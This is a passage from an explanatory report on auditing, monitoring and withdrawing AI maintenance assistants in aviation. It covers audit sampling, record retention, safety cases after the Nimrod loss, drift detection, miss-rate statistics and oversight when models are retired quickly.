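The postponed inspection shows whether the gearbox was sound, but that is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. If one gearbox in 1,000 has a hidden fault, a planner who defers every inspection without checking any data will be right 999 times in 1,000. A careful planner can still have the bad luck to defer the inspection of a faulty gearbox. The auditor should judge the deferral by what the planner knew or could have found out. If the inspection reveals a broken bearing, the auditor should use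 it to learn what the sensors missed.

### Decisions, models and organisations

An audit of one decision, like the one above, shows what went wrong with one gearbox. In an audit of the model, the auditor estimates how often it goes wrong by examining the test results for the version in service and running new cases that the developers have never seen. In an audit of the organisation, the auditor checks whether anyone would notice an error and act on it, for example by reviewing who may use the assistant and what happened after its last known error. An airline with excellent procedures could pass the organisational audit while using a poor model, or it could have a good model that planners use for aircraft outside its operational design domain.

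Auditors of an organisation can easily end up checking only its documents. After the fatal 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, a witness told Lord Cullen's inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. An auditor of the gearbox assistant should sit with a planner, watch a live deferral and then look for its record.

No auditor can examine every decision. If an operator of 100 helicopters makes 1,200 deferrals a year and 2% have a serious flaw, a random sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one flawed deferral. A sample of about 150 raises that chance to 95%. A second, targeted sample can cover the riskiest cases, such as deferrals that planners accepted within seconds or that preceded a bad finding. The auditor should report the two samples separately, because results from the targeted one will overstate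 how common the flaws are.

The auditor, not the operator, should choose the cases and draw them from the planning system's list of changed due dates. A sample from the assistant's log would leave out every decision that the log failed to record. For a system that raises alerts, the sample should also include components that had no alert, or the audit can't find faults that the system missed.

To audit a decision, an auditor needs the complete record, an interview with the planner and sometimes the removed bearing. To audit a model, the auditor must be able to run cases of their own choosing on the version in service, and also needs the test data and a list of changes. A supplier's polished demonstration is no substitute. Access to the model's internal calculations would help explain an error, but the auditor can measure the error rate without it.

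An auditor's independence depends on who chose them, who pays them, and who can suppress their report. European maintenance organisations must already have a compliance monitoring function, and its staff could audit deferrals if they played no part in buying or running the assistant. They probably lack the skills to audit the model, and the supplier shouldn't be the only source of that expertise.

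Suppliers may refuse access to prompts, training data or model weights because these are trade secrets. Letting the auditor read sensitive material on the supplier's premises, or submit test cases without seeing the code, can settle many disputes. Similarly, the EU AI Act lets authorities demand documentation and data sets for high-risk systems, but source code only if they need it and other methods have proved insufficient. They must also protect confidential information. The Act gives an airline's own auditor no such right of access, so the airline has to write one into the contract before it buys the system.

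Export controls are harder to negotiate away. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The controls cover military aircraft data and the technology for some turbine-engine parts, and either may appear in the passages an assistant retrieves. The operator may need a licence or an auditor of an eligible nationality. Otherwise, a cleared person can run the outside auditor's tests and pass on only the results, though the auditor then has to trust that person.

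### How long do the records have to last?

Existing maintenance rules and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require different kinds of record.

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| European maintenance organisations (145.A.55) | Details of the work, with the associated maintenance data | 3 years after release |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that a high-risk system logs automatically | 6 months |
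| AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical documentation for a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market |

Maintenance records show what technicians did and who released the aircraft. Postponing an inspection involves no work on the aircraft, so a requirement to record work doesn't cover the planner's reasons or the assistant's advice. The US process-safety rule for refineries similarly requires a record of each inspection's date, inspector, equipment, method and result, but not of the forecast that determined when the inspection took place.

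The logs required by the AI Act would show more of what the system did but little about the condition of the machine. They are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The Act lists required log fields only for certain biometric systems, so a supplier might comply without keeping every retrieved passage. The logging duties probably would not apply to the gearbox assistant.

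Six months is also too short for this use. At five flight hours a day, a gearbox inspected every 1,000 hours goes 200 days between inspections, so an operator that kept the log only for the minimum period could delete it before technicians next opened the gearbox. The Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, which here should mean at least until the inspection findings are available. Keeping the log for three years, as with maintenance records, would be simpler, but a model like GPT-5 would no longer be available by then, so the log has to be understandable without rerunning the model.

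### From records to an assurance case

Records of individual decisions don't show that the assistant is safe enough to use. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case when the subject is safety, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the gearbox assistant, the main claim might be that planners can safely use it to postpone inspections by up to 50 hours.

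| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral exceeds the programme's limit | Tests of the program that rejects later dates | An outdated limit in the program |
| The assistant detects at least 90% of hidden faults | Trial with 29 known faults, none missed | A new model version or gearbox type |
| Oil analysis detects at least 90% of the faults the assistant misses | Trial with 29 such faults, none missed | Faults that shed no metal |
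| Planners check the original records | Test cases with an oil report missing from the answer | A heavier workload than in the test |

The earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 for deferrals on a faulty gearbox comes from the two miss rates in the second and third claims. An auditor can challenge each link separately, starting with the last column. The planet gear on LN-OJF, for instance, broke without any warning from the particle detectors.

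The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen when nobody challenges a safety case. On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009 after an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

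Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the manufacturer. The RAF's own engineers and crews at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although about 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been properly resolved. He calls this "paper safety" and says that safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence.

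Haddon-Cave still defends safety cases, calling them "invaluable" when people use them properly. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. On this view, the accident is a reason to do the analysis well rather than to abandon it. The argument is convincing for the fire risk, because a competent team could have found the hazard of fuel next to a pipe at 400 degrees. It is less reassuring about hazards that nobody yet understands, which are more likely with a new kind of AI model.

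Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He recommended short, plain documents in proportion to the risk, written in-house with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and to state where controls fall short. Kelly also warned that teams often lack someone with the skill to challenge the argument, and that elaborate diagrams can make a weak argument look convincing.

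An airline that followed this advice would have its planners and gearbox engineers write the case, and have someone outside the project look for flaws in it. The supplier would contribute test results, but buying a finished case from the supplier would repeat the Nimrod arrangement. Language models can help with the analysis, and the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* can run the same system through several models and show engineers where the results differ. But such tools also make it easy to produce long documents, and excessive length is the first fault on Haddon-Cave's list.

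He also complained of safety cases that sat on shelves after they were written. To prevent this, the airline can attach an action to each entry in the table's last column. For example, when the supplier retires the model, the trial with 29 faults no longer supports the second claim. Planners then stop using the assistant for deferrals until someone has repeated the trial on the replacement model.

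## How can failures be detected once the system is in service?

An assurance case relies on tests done before the system entered service, and those tests can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. An airline may move aircraft to a hotter region, or a supplier may redesign a part. Either can cause what engineers call drift, a change in the data or in the relation between data and faults that makes earlier test results less applicable. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes the same problem in software that predicts computer failures, where new features, workloads or hardware can reduce accuracy.

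### An alert that a redesign made obsolete

The fan air modulating valve on the Boeing 737 MAX helps to cool hot air taken from the engine. Warnings about the valve became a leading cause of schedule interruptions for the aircraft, and the supplier found that the main fault was a tearing seal. Boeing built an alert that detected the early signs of a tear.

*Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by three Boeing employees (Sindewald, Latini and Rice, 2025), reports that the supplier then modified the valve to deal with the tearing, which made the alert obsolete on every modified valve. Boeing is suppressing the alert for operators that have reported making the change. So many valves needed it that the process has taken years and is still going on.

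The absence of an alert suggests that the seal is intact on an old valve, but it suggests very little on a modified one, because the modified valve's remaining failure modes are less clear and Boeing has not yet built an alert for them. Operators therefore need to know which version each aircraft has. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), similarly advises operators to consider tracking parts that can move between monitored and unmonitored aircraft.

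### Early signs and evidence of error

Most measurements an operator can take day to day give an early sign of trouble, but only what people find in the equipment itself shows that the system was wrong.

| Measure | What a change may mean | Evidence of error? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, frozen or out-of-range readings | A broken sensor or data link | No, but the output may be worthless |
| Usual level and spread of readings | New routes, climate or parts | No |
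| Alerts per 1,000 flights | More faults, a bad sensor or a worse model | No |
| Share of alerts that people reject | A worse model, new staff or a heavier workload | No |
| Faults found in parts that had no alert | More misses | Yes |
| Workshop findings on removed parts | More false alarms | Yes, if the workshop can detect the fault |

Missing data is usually the quickest problem to find. A data-card fault hid 667 particle warnings on the helicopter G-REDL. The FAA now advises operators to explain how they will raise an alert if any part of the chain from aircraft to analyst is missing.

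The UK CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018) allows at most 25 hours without a successful download of the main vibration measurements, or 10 hours for a component that engineers are already watching closely. The CAA also warns that some fatigue failures may be detectable only a few hours before the part breaks, so a part could still break between downloads.

**Changed readings** are harder to interpret. Potts and colleagues had emissions measurements for only one gas turbine. On the other 56, firing temperature averaged half a standard deviation lower and varied almost twice as much. An airline could compare this year's readings with the training data in the same way, but a difference would not show that the forecasts had become worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that only some changes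 in data reduce a model's performance. Their method monitors disagreement between models, and in tests that included hospital data it raised few alarms over harmless changes.

Potts and colleagues also had their model predict each turbine's next sensor readings, which engineers can check almost immediately. Growing errors are a useful warning, but small errors are weaker evidence that the model is reliable, since it could predict temperatures well and emissions badly.

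Alert rates need both an upper and a lower limit, because a sudden fall may mean that parts are healthier or that the system has stopped detecting damage. The CAA's target is no more than one alert leading to maintenance per 50 flight hours. It also suggests that no more than 5% of all alerts should lead to maintenance, but if taken literally, a system whose alerts were all correct would fail that target. More usefully, the CAA separates alerts that engineers dismiss after looking at the data from those that lead to unnecessary work. Operators should also count them separately, because only the second kind disturbs a sound gearbox.

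**Overrides** are easy to count. Sindewald and colleagues propose treating an alert as poor if operators often reject it or let it expire, and calculating precision and recall only for the worst alerts. This makes sense for a catalogue of thousands of alerts, most of which concern delays and costs. It is the wrong filter for safety-critical alerts, because planners could accept every alert from a system that misses half the faults. Automation bias may also raise acceptance. Sindewald and colleagues note that missing data or a shortage of spares can make a good alert look bad, so planners should record why they rejected it.

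All these measures need to be broken down by aircraft type and site. If a system misses 5 of 100 faults on one type and 6 of 10 on another, its overall miss rate is 10%. That may be within the limit, even though the system misses most of the faults on the second type.

### When nobody learns the outcome

Calculating a system's error rate requires true outcomes, which are missing most of the time in maintenance. When technicians remove a pump because of a forecast, nobody learns when it would have failed, and if the system raises no alert, they may not look for a fault until it causes trouble. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, lists substitutes that developers use in such cases, including measures of uncertainty and comparison with a second model.

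These gaps distort even simple statistics. Suppose five of ten pumps fail without warning after 600 flights, and technicians remove the other five after 800 flights on the model's advice, although they would have lasted 1,200. The true average life is 900 flights, but an analyst would calculate 700 by treating the removals as failures, or 600 by leaving them out. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), which presents a method for finding what would have to change to avoid a predicted failure, warns against both approaches.

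Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, instead records each removed pump as having lasted at least 800 flights. This is better, but the usual methods assume that a pump's removal had nothing to do with how close it was to failing. A good forecasting model breaks that assumption because it picks out the pumps that are about to fail. The analyst would then overestimate how long pumps last, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

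Suppliers can report good figures without solving this problem. Honeywell says in *moving beyond the hype of predictive maintenance* that its service for auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply power on the ground, has reached "99 percent predictive accuracy" and cut the no-fault-found rate to 1.5%. That rate is normally the share of removed parts in which a workshop finds nothing wrong. It reflects false alarms, so a service that raised alerts only in the clearest cases could achieve it and still miss many failures. Honeywell's claim that disruptions caused by these units fell by 30–50% is more informative about misses, because it implies that at least half the disruptions still happened.

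### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Operators can recover some of the missing outcomes, but every method costs money or time and leaves something out.

| Method | What it shows | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown of removed parts | Damage at the time of removal | Workshop hours, sometimes the part | Parts that had no alert |
| Running removed parts to failure on a test rig | Remaining life | The part and the rig | Loads that occur only in flight |
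| Conventional inspection of a random sample | Misses | Time on the ground, disturbed parts | Faults that the inspection can't detect |
| Parallel running of the old method and the AI | Disagreements in every case | Nearly the full cost of both | Faults that both miss |

Teardowns are the natural place to start, because the part is already off the aircraft. Boeing describes removing components early for detailed teardowns while it validates new forecasting procedures. The results have to reach the people who run the system. The CAA added this to its guidance in 2012 after accident investigators recommended it. Pratt & Whitney's fan-blade inspectors never received such reports. Workshops should also examine some parts that arrive for routine overhaul without an alert, because teardowns of flagged parts alone reveal false alarms but not missed faults.

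Re-inspecting a random sample of the parts a tool has cleared gives an estimate, though often a rough one, of how many defects it missed. Suppose an image tool clears 10,000 panels in a month, and inspectors re-examine 200 of them, chosen at random. At ten minutes each, this takes about 33 hours. If the inspectors find one cracked panel, the best estimate is that the tool missed 50, but the true number could plausibly be from 1 to about 280. If they find none, the tool could still have missed up to about 150.

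Random inspection is unlikely to find very rare faults. If one gearbox in 1,000 has a hidden fault, opening 100 at random gives only a 10% chance of including a faulty one, and technicians may damage some of the sound ones. It is better to look for such faults in gearboxes that are already open for another reason.

Running an independent check alongside the system produces evidence fastest. The CAA requires such a check on ground-based vibration-monitoring equipment if the equipment uses ordinary commercial computers and software and a failure could have serious consequences. The check can be a physical inspection, or the data can be processed on a second, dissimilar system. With the authority's agreement, an operator may stop the check once it has established that the processed data are sound. Stopping is reasonable for fixed software, but an AI model can drift after the check has ended.

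Operators can also accidentally lose their best source of data on outcomes by cutting back inspections. Under the CAA's *AMC M.A.302(g) Aircraft maintenance programme*, a reliability programme checks that maintenance tasks are effective, and its results may lead an operator to lengthen an interval or delete a task. An inspection that has found nothing for five years is an obvious candidate for either change. But if an AI system monitors the same part, that inspection may be the only way to find faults the system misses.

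### How long can a doubled miss rate go unnoticed?

Even when misses come to light, there may be too few to reveal a trend. Suppose a system normally misses two faults a year across a fleet, and the operator counts misses each year and raises an alarm if the count reaches a set level. If misses happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of exactly *k* in one year is

e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

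Adding up these chances gives the following results.

| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm in a normal year (*λ* = 2) | Chance of catching a doubled rate within a year (*λ* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 misses | 14% | 57% |
| 5 misses | 5.3% | 37% |
| 6 misses | 1.7% | 21% |

If a system normally misses about two faults a year, an operator that wants false alarms in fewer than 5% of years has to set the alarm at six missed faults in a year. If the miss rate then doubles, the operator has only about a 21% chance of noticing within a year and a 52% chance within three. On average the alarm takes almost five years to go off, by which time the system has missed about 19 faults instead of 9.

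This assumes that somebody eventually discovers every miss. If only half are discovered, the operator would normally count one a year, and the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% is four a year. The chance of catching a doubled rate within a year then falls to 14%.

The 5% limit is probably a bad choice for this purpose, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation, which does far less harm than a missed crack. If the alarm level were four misses a year, the operator would investigate needlessly about one year in seven and detect a doubled miss rate more than half the time. If the fault could bring down a helicopter, engineers should investigate every confirmed miss and use the yearly count only to look for a trend.

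Small fleets provide even less data. The CAA's *Appendix I to AMC M.A.302 and AMC M.B.301(b)* warns operators with fewer than six aircraft of a type that a rate of zero may reflect too little data, and that one event can reach an alert level. It recommends engineering judgement and comparison with other operators.

### Pooling several fleets

Operators that use the same system can combine their counts. Suppose each fleet normally has two misses a year, the rate doubles in every fleet, and false alarms must stay below 5%.

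| Fleets pooled | Normal misses a year | Alarm level | Chance of catching a doubled rate within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 84% |

The gain from pooling depends on the miss rate rising in every fleet. If it doubles only for the one operator that flies from a humid coast, the total for five fleets rises from 10 to 12, and the chance of an alarm is 16%, slightly lower than if that operator had monitored its own count alone. It makes sense to check both the pooled count and each fleet's own, although five separate alarms, each set at six misses, would together produce a false alarm in about 8% of years.

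Differences between operators can also create a trend where none exists. The CAA accepts pooling their data only if the aircraft, and how they are flown and maintained, are substantially the same. It warns that differences in use are especially likely to corrupt the analysis. An operator that flies twice as many hours will normally have about twice as many misses, so analysts should at least compare misses per flight hour. Hours may also be the wrong unit for some parts. Landing gear wears mainly with each landing, so an airline with short flights will look worse per hour than one with long flights.

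### One faulty update, many aircraft

Aircraft designers limit the danger of a single failure by duplicating equipment, as with the two engines of an airliner. Shared software weakens this protection. Suppose that at any moment one engine in 1,000 has a developing fault, and the monitoring system misses 10% of them. If the faults and the misses are independent, the chance that both engines on an aircraft have an unreported fault is 1 in 100 million. If a software update accidentally stops all the alerts, that chance rises to 1 in a million on the same day for every aircraft that uses the system.

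Suppliers increasingly monitor equipment for several airlines at once. French Bee and Air Caraïbes, for example, have chosen Safran's FleetLife to monitor the landing gear on all 13 of their Airbus A350s, Military & Aerospace Electronics reports. A wrong threshold in the service could affect both airlines, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. People noticed within hours because the screens turned blue. If a maintenance model stopped reporting faults, the failure would be harder to notice because the output would look the same as if the fleet were healthy.

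Monitoring the alert rate is the best way to detect an update that has stopped all alerts. If 1,000 aircraft normally produce 10 alerts a day in total, about seven hours without one would be suspicious, because a working system would produce such a gap only 5% of the time. A supplier that installs the update on 50 aircraft first exposes far fewer people to a fault, but has to wait six days for equally strong evidence. It can shorten the wait by running the old version on the same data and comparing the alerts. If an update stopped detecting just one kind of crack, the total might barely change, and finding the fault would require test cases with that kind of crack.

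### Taking away the system's authority

Practical guidance on AI in service "remains vague", according to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), and much of it leaves the details to developers and operators. An operator should write its own procedure before it needs one, because a planner with a full flight schedule will find reasons to wait. The procedure for the gearbox assistant might begin like this.

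| What happens | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Vibration data are missing for one helicopter | No deferral for that helicopter |
| The alert or override rate leaves its normal range | A second engineer reviews every deferral until someone finds the cause |
| The yearly count of misses reaches the alarm level | No deferrals anywhere in the fleet |
| One confirmed miss could have caused an accident | No deferrals anywhere in the fleet, from that day |

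A named engineer in the continuing-airworthiness organisation should be able to withdraw the system from service without asking the supplier or a commercial manager. Restoring it should require evidence that the cause is gone and more than one signature.

Notification of a failure starts with the planners and technicians who use the system, because they might otherwise keep relying on an earlier answer. The supplier also has to know, because other customers may have the same fault. In its guidance, the FAA asks operators that aren't required to have their own continuing surveillance system to report two kinds of error to the FAA and the design approval holder. These are faults that the system should have detected under its certification but that only maintenance revealed, and detected faults that workshop tests did not confirm.

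This covers only systems the FAA has approved for maintenance credit. For an assistant that only advises, the airline would have to require the supplier by contract to tell every customer about a serious miss.

Past decisions need to be reviewed in order of danger, starting with helicopters still flying on a deferral. An operator of 100 helicopters that makes 1,200 deferrals a year, each lasting up to ten days, has at most about 33 such helicopters at any moment. Older deferrals have already ended in a gearbox inspection, so auditors can review them later to find out when the problem began.

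If a version of an image tool turns out to be faulty, the operator has to find every panel that it cleared. The list can be long, because a wrongly cleared panel may not be inspected again for years. Drift makes the search harder because, unlike a faulty update, it has no installation date to search from. The safest starting point is the last time a teardown or random inspection showed the tool working properly, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem.

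**Work without the system** means going back to the conventional task, as the FAA suggests when data are missing. For the gearboxes, that task is the inspection at its original due time. A hangar that can open five extra gearboxes a day needs a week to clear the 33, and helicopters already past their original due time should stay on the ground until they are inspected. An operator that has cut hangar space and staff because the AI made inspections more flexible may need a month, and will be under pressure to switch the system back on. It can check whether it still has enough capacity by planning one week a year without the assistant and counting the inspections it fails to fit in.

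## Can oversight keep pace with changing AI models?

An operator that withdraws a faulty model has to test a replacement, and by the time it finishes, the supplier may be about to retire the replacement too. People often describe this as oversight falling behind AI, but it involves three separate gaps:

- **The rules gap:** standards take years to write, while suppliers release new models every few months.
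- **The testing gap:** evidence about a model accumulates more slowly than models change.
- **The review gap:** software produces recommendations faster than people can check them.

A measure that narrows one gap may leave the others as they were, or even widen them.

### Seven years for one standard

ED-324/ARP6983 will be a standard for developing machine learning for aircraft and air traffic equipment. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is preparing it with its American counterpart, SAE International.

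| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The two bodies form a joint committee |
| April 2021 | The committee publishes its concerns about existing standards |
| December 2024 | It publishes a taxonomy |
| April 2025 | The first SAE ballot ends, with about 1,800 comments to address |
| August 2025 | The draft opens for public comment, with publication planned for June 2026 |
| October 2026 | EUROCAE still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December |

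The dates up to 2025 come from SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the latest target comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*. The standard had apparently not been published by the start of December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern was that the standard might come too late to support the agency's AI rules. EASA did publish its first proposal while the standard was still a draft.

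Seven years is not unusual for this kind of work. In EUROCAE's *Broadcast 24* (2026), the chair of another working group says that a standard for satellite-based landing equipment took about a decade. She calls standardisation slow and tedious but defends the long paper trail because it shows why each standard ended up as it did.

Comparing these dates with model releases also exaggerates the problem, because a good standard doesn't need rewriting for every product. DO-178C dates from 2011 and still applies to aircraft software written this year, because it covers how engineers develop and check software, whatever the software does. ED-324 could last as long for the techniques it covers.

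The delay matters more for techniques the standard leaves out. Its first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, at assurance level C or below. That suits a crack detector much better than a language model, which learns mostly from unlabelled text and often from reinforcement learning as well. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. Even then, the standard would not directly apply to an assistant in a planning office, which is neither aircraft nor air traffic equipment.

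Authorities can approve a system before a standard exists. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace asked the FAA to accept a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Both sides chose a function whose failure would have only minor effects. Collins described the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. This narrows the gap in the rules for one product, but it requires specialists' time on both sides.

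### How many models can an authority examine?

The number of inspectors an authority employs is a poor measure of its capacity to oversee AI, because an experienced airworthiness inspector may never have had to judge a detection trial for a neural network. In its September 2026 paper, EASA asks authorities to consider what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they would have to send out for independent assessment. It suggests they start by finding out where the aviation industry already uses AI in safety-related work, and where they use it themselves. It also suggests a group with skills in safety, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. Authorities that have not yet taken these first steps are some way from examining individual models.

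Suppose an authority oversees 150 organisations, each with two AI tools that are updated once a year. If it spends three days on each update, it needs 900 working days a year, or between four and five specialists each working 200 days. If the 150 organisations share only 20 products, the authority could spend ten days examining each new version once, then half a day on each organisation's use of each tool. The total would fall to 350 days.

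Sharing the work like this narrows the rules gap and the testing gap, but someone must have the right to examine the product. An authority that oversees only the airline may have no power to demand test data from the company that trained the model.

### Models that last little more than a year

Anthropic was founded two years after the standards committee began work. By 3 December 2026 the company had retired 20 versions of Claude, according to its *Model deprecations*. The table combines some dates from that source with dates published by OpenAI. The starting dates come from the version names and can differ slightly from the release dates.

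| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. It may retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. If a full retest takes three months, an airline that starts retesting when Anthropic gives notice could be without a tested assistant for a month.

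Even with six months' notice of a model's retirement, customers can have less than six months to test its replacement. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement on 11 June 2026 and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, so a customer that follows the current recommendation had 73 days to test it before GPT-5 shut down on 11 December. GPT-6.2 Sol came out during that period, on 17 November.

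An operator can get more time with a model by checking how long it is guaranteed to remain available before choosing it. Anthropic promises not to retire Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, but guarantees Opus 4.6 only until 5 February 2027. An airline that picked the older model in December 2026 because it had a longer record could lose it in two months.

### Too few faults to test every version

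An operator that sees five suitable faults a year would take almost six years to collect the 29 needed for the gearbox assistant's trial, and a supplier might retire four or five versions of the assistant in that time. Ten such operators pooling their faults would collect 50 a year and could assemble a new set in about seven months.

The operator could test every version on the same 29 faults, but the test would become weaker each time as developers fixed the cases that earlier versions had missed. An independent laboratory could slow this by pooling faults from competing operators, keeping them secret and reporting only whether each version passed. This is probably the most useful thing the industry could do about the testing gap, though the operators would have to share data about their own failures.

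A test can also become too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one. A model that detects 95% of faults has a 23% chance of finding all 29 faults in a test, and one that detects 99% has a 75% chance. If both find all 29, the test doesn't show which is better. It also doesn't cover anything new that a later version can do. If the old assistant could only read records and the new one can also change due dates, finding the same 29 faults is no evidence that it changes the right dates.

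Published evaluations have the same problem. The best known AssetOpsBench score for the standard set-up came from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027. In February 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which its own researchers had used to study written reasoning. Official research can be even slower. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on ways to test machine learning in aircraft, covers work that ended in September 2024 and came out 21 months later. Its methods may still be sound, as NASA's rule of 29 flaws is, but a result for a retired model is weak evidence about its successor.

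Suppliers also change the tools that testers use. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its online evaluation service, so customers who kept test cases and grading rules there had to move them to other software. Anthropic no longer lets customers set the temperature on its newer models, and its latest interface returns an error if they try. A test procedure that starts by setting the temperature to zero will therefore fail, and the operator has to write and check a new one before testing the model.

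### 2,000 recommendations a day

Suppose an airline group's systems produce 2,000 maintenance recommendations a day, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to trace each one to the original records. Tracing them all would take 500 hours a day, or 62.5 eight-hour shifts. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, covering every day of the year would require about 104 reviewers.

With eight reviewers on duty, each recommendation would get less than two minutes. A reviewer could read the recommendation in that time, but could not also check the oil report for a metal particle the assistant had failed to mention. A software update could double the number of recommendations overnight, but an airline needs years to train another experienced engineer.

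The most effective remedy is to prioritize recommendations for review by how serious their consequences could be. If only 60 of the 2,000 recommendations bear on safety-critical decisions, reviewing them takes 15 hours, or about two shifts. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would show whether serious cases are being misclassified.

The assistant should not sort recommendations into critical and routine. If it labelled 5% of the critical ones as routine, three a day would not get full review, or almost 1,100 a year. A fixed list of critical tasks and parts is safer because engineers and the authority can inspect it. The list can still be wrong, however. Boeing classed the failure of the MD-11 bearing as harmless, so such a list would probably have omitted it.

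The operator can also limit the harm from slow review by keeping each inspection at its original due time until someone approves its postponement. A backlog of unread recommendations then costs money but does not leave aircraft flying with gearboxes overdue for inspection.

Warnings cannot wait for review, because an unread alert about a failing gearbox leaves the helicopter in service. It was dangerous that nobody saw the 667 particle warnings on G-REDL. An operator with too few reviewers should review warnings first and let deferrals wait.

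### Keeping the version that passed

The strongest reply is that an operator does not have to adopt new models. It can test one version and keep it unchanged, however fast suppliers release others. Aircraft already fly with software that engineers approved many years ago.

Freezing a model after deployment works well for a forecasting model or crack detector that runs on the operator's own computer. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that either meets its requirements or does not. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's first approvals will likewise focus on models that nobody updates after deployment. Freezing narrows the testing gap most, because faults found years apart all count as evidence about the same model. It also gives rule-makers more time. It has little effect on the review gap, because a frozen model can still produce 2,000 recommendations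 a day.

**Hosted services** are the clearest exception, because the supplier decides when to withdraw a version. An airline can avoid this by running a model whose weights it can download, or by paying for dedicated access where the supplier offers it. If it rents a model instead, it should request a dated version. When Anthropic retires that version, requests to it fail, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook. If the airline instead used a name that always points to the newest version, the model could change while the screen looked the same.

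People who use a chatbot through its website have even less control. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It made no change at that time for customers whose own software called the same models.

A frozen model still depends on an operating system, a graphics driver and other software that need security fixes. Skipping a fix keeps the tested system unchanged but could leave a known vulnerability open to attackers. Installing it may change how the computer rounds numbers, which can change a language model's answer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis whenever the platform changes, and an earlier certification does not automatically carry over. The operator can therefore freeze the model's weights but has to update the software around them and retest the whole system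 after each fix.

**Changed manuals** can make an assistant's previously correct answers wrong, such as when a manufacturer lowers a vibration limit. Updating the documents the assistant searches usually fixes this, but the language model may have learned the old limit in training and still repeat it. After every revision, testers can ask the assistant for each changed limit and compare its answers with the manual. When an aircraft type's manuals are revised often, the system as a whole never stays unchanged for long.

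**Unapproved tools** can make freezing a model ineffective. A technician who finds the official assistant slow and two years out of date may photograph a fault and ask a chatbot on a personal phone, which the airline's freeze does not cover. Banning phones would stop some of this, but the rest would be hidden. It is better to ask staff what they use and why, without threatening punishment, and then make the approved tool good enough that they have little reason to use another.

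Freezing also has a cost in safety if the newer model is better. Suppose ten serious faults develop in six months. The current version misses 10% of them, or one. A new version probably misses 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it has a defect that makes it miss half. If the operator adopts it at once, the expected number of misses is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95

This average is almost the same as the one miss expected from waiting. But it includes a one-in-ten chance of missing about five faults, and a short trial could detect a defect that large. A version that misses half of all faults would find ten test faults in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. A sensible policy is therefore to freeze the version in use only while testing the next one.

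### Deciding in advance what each change requires

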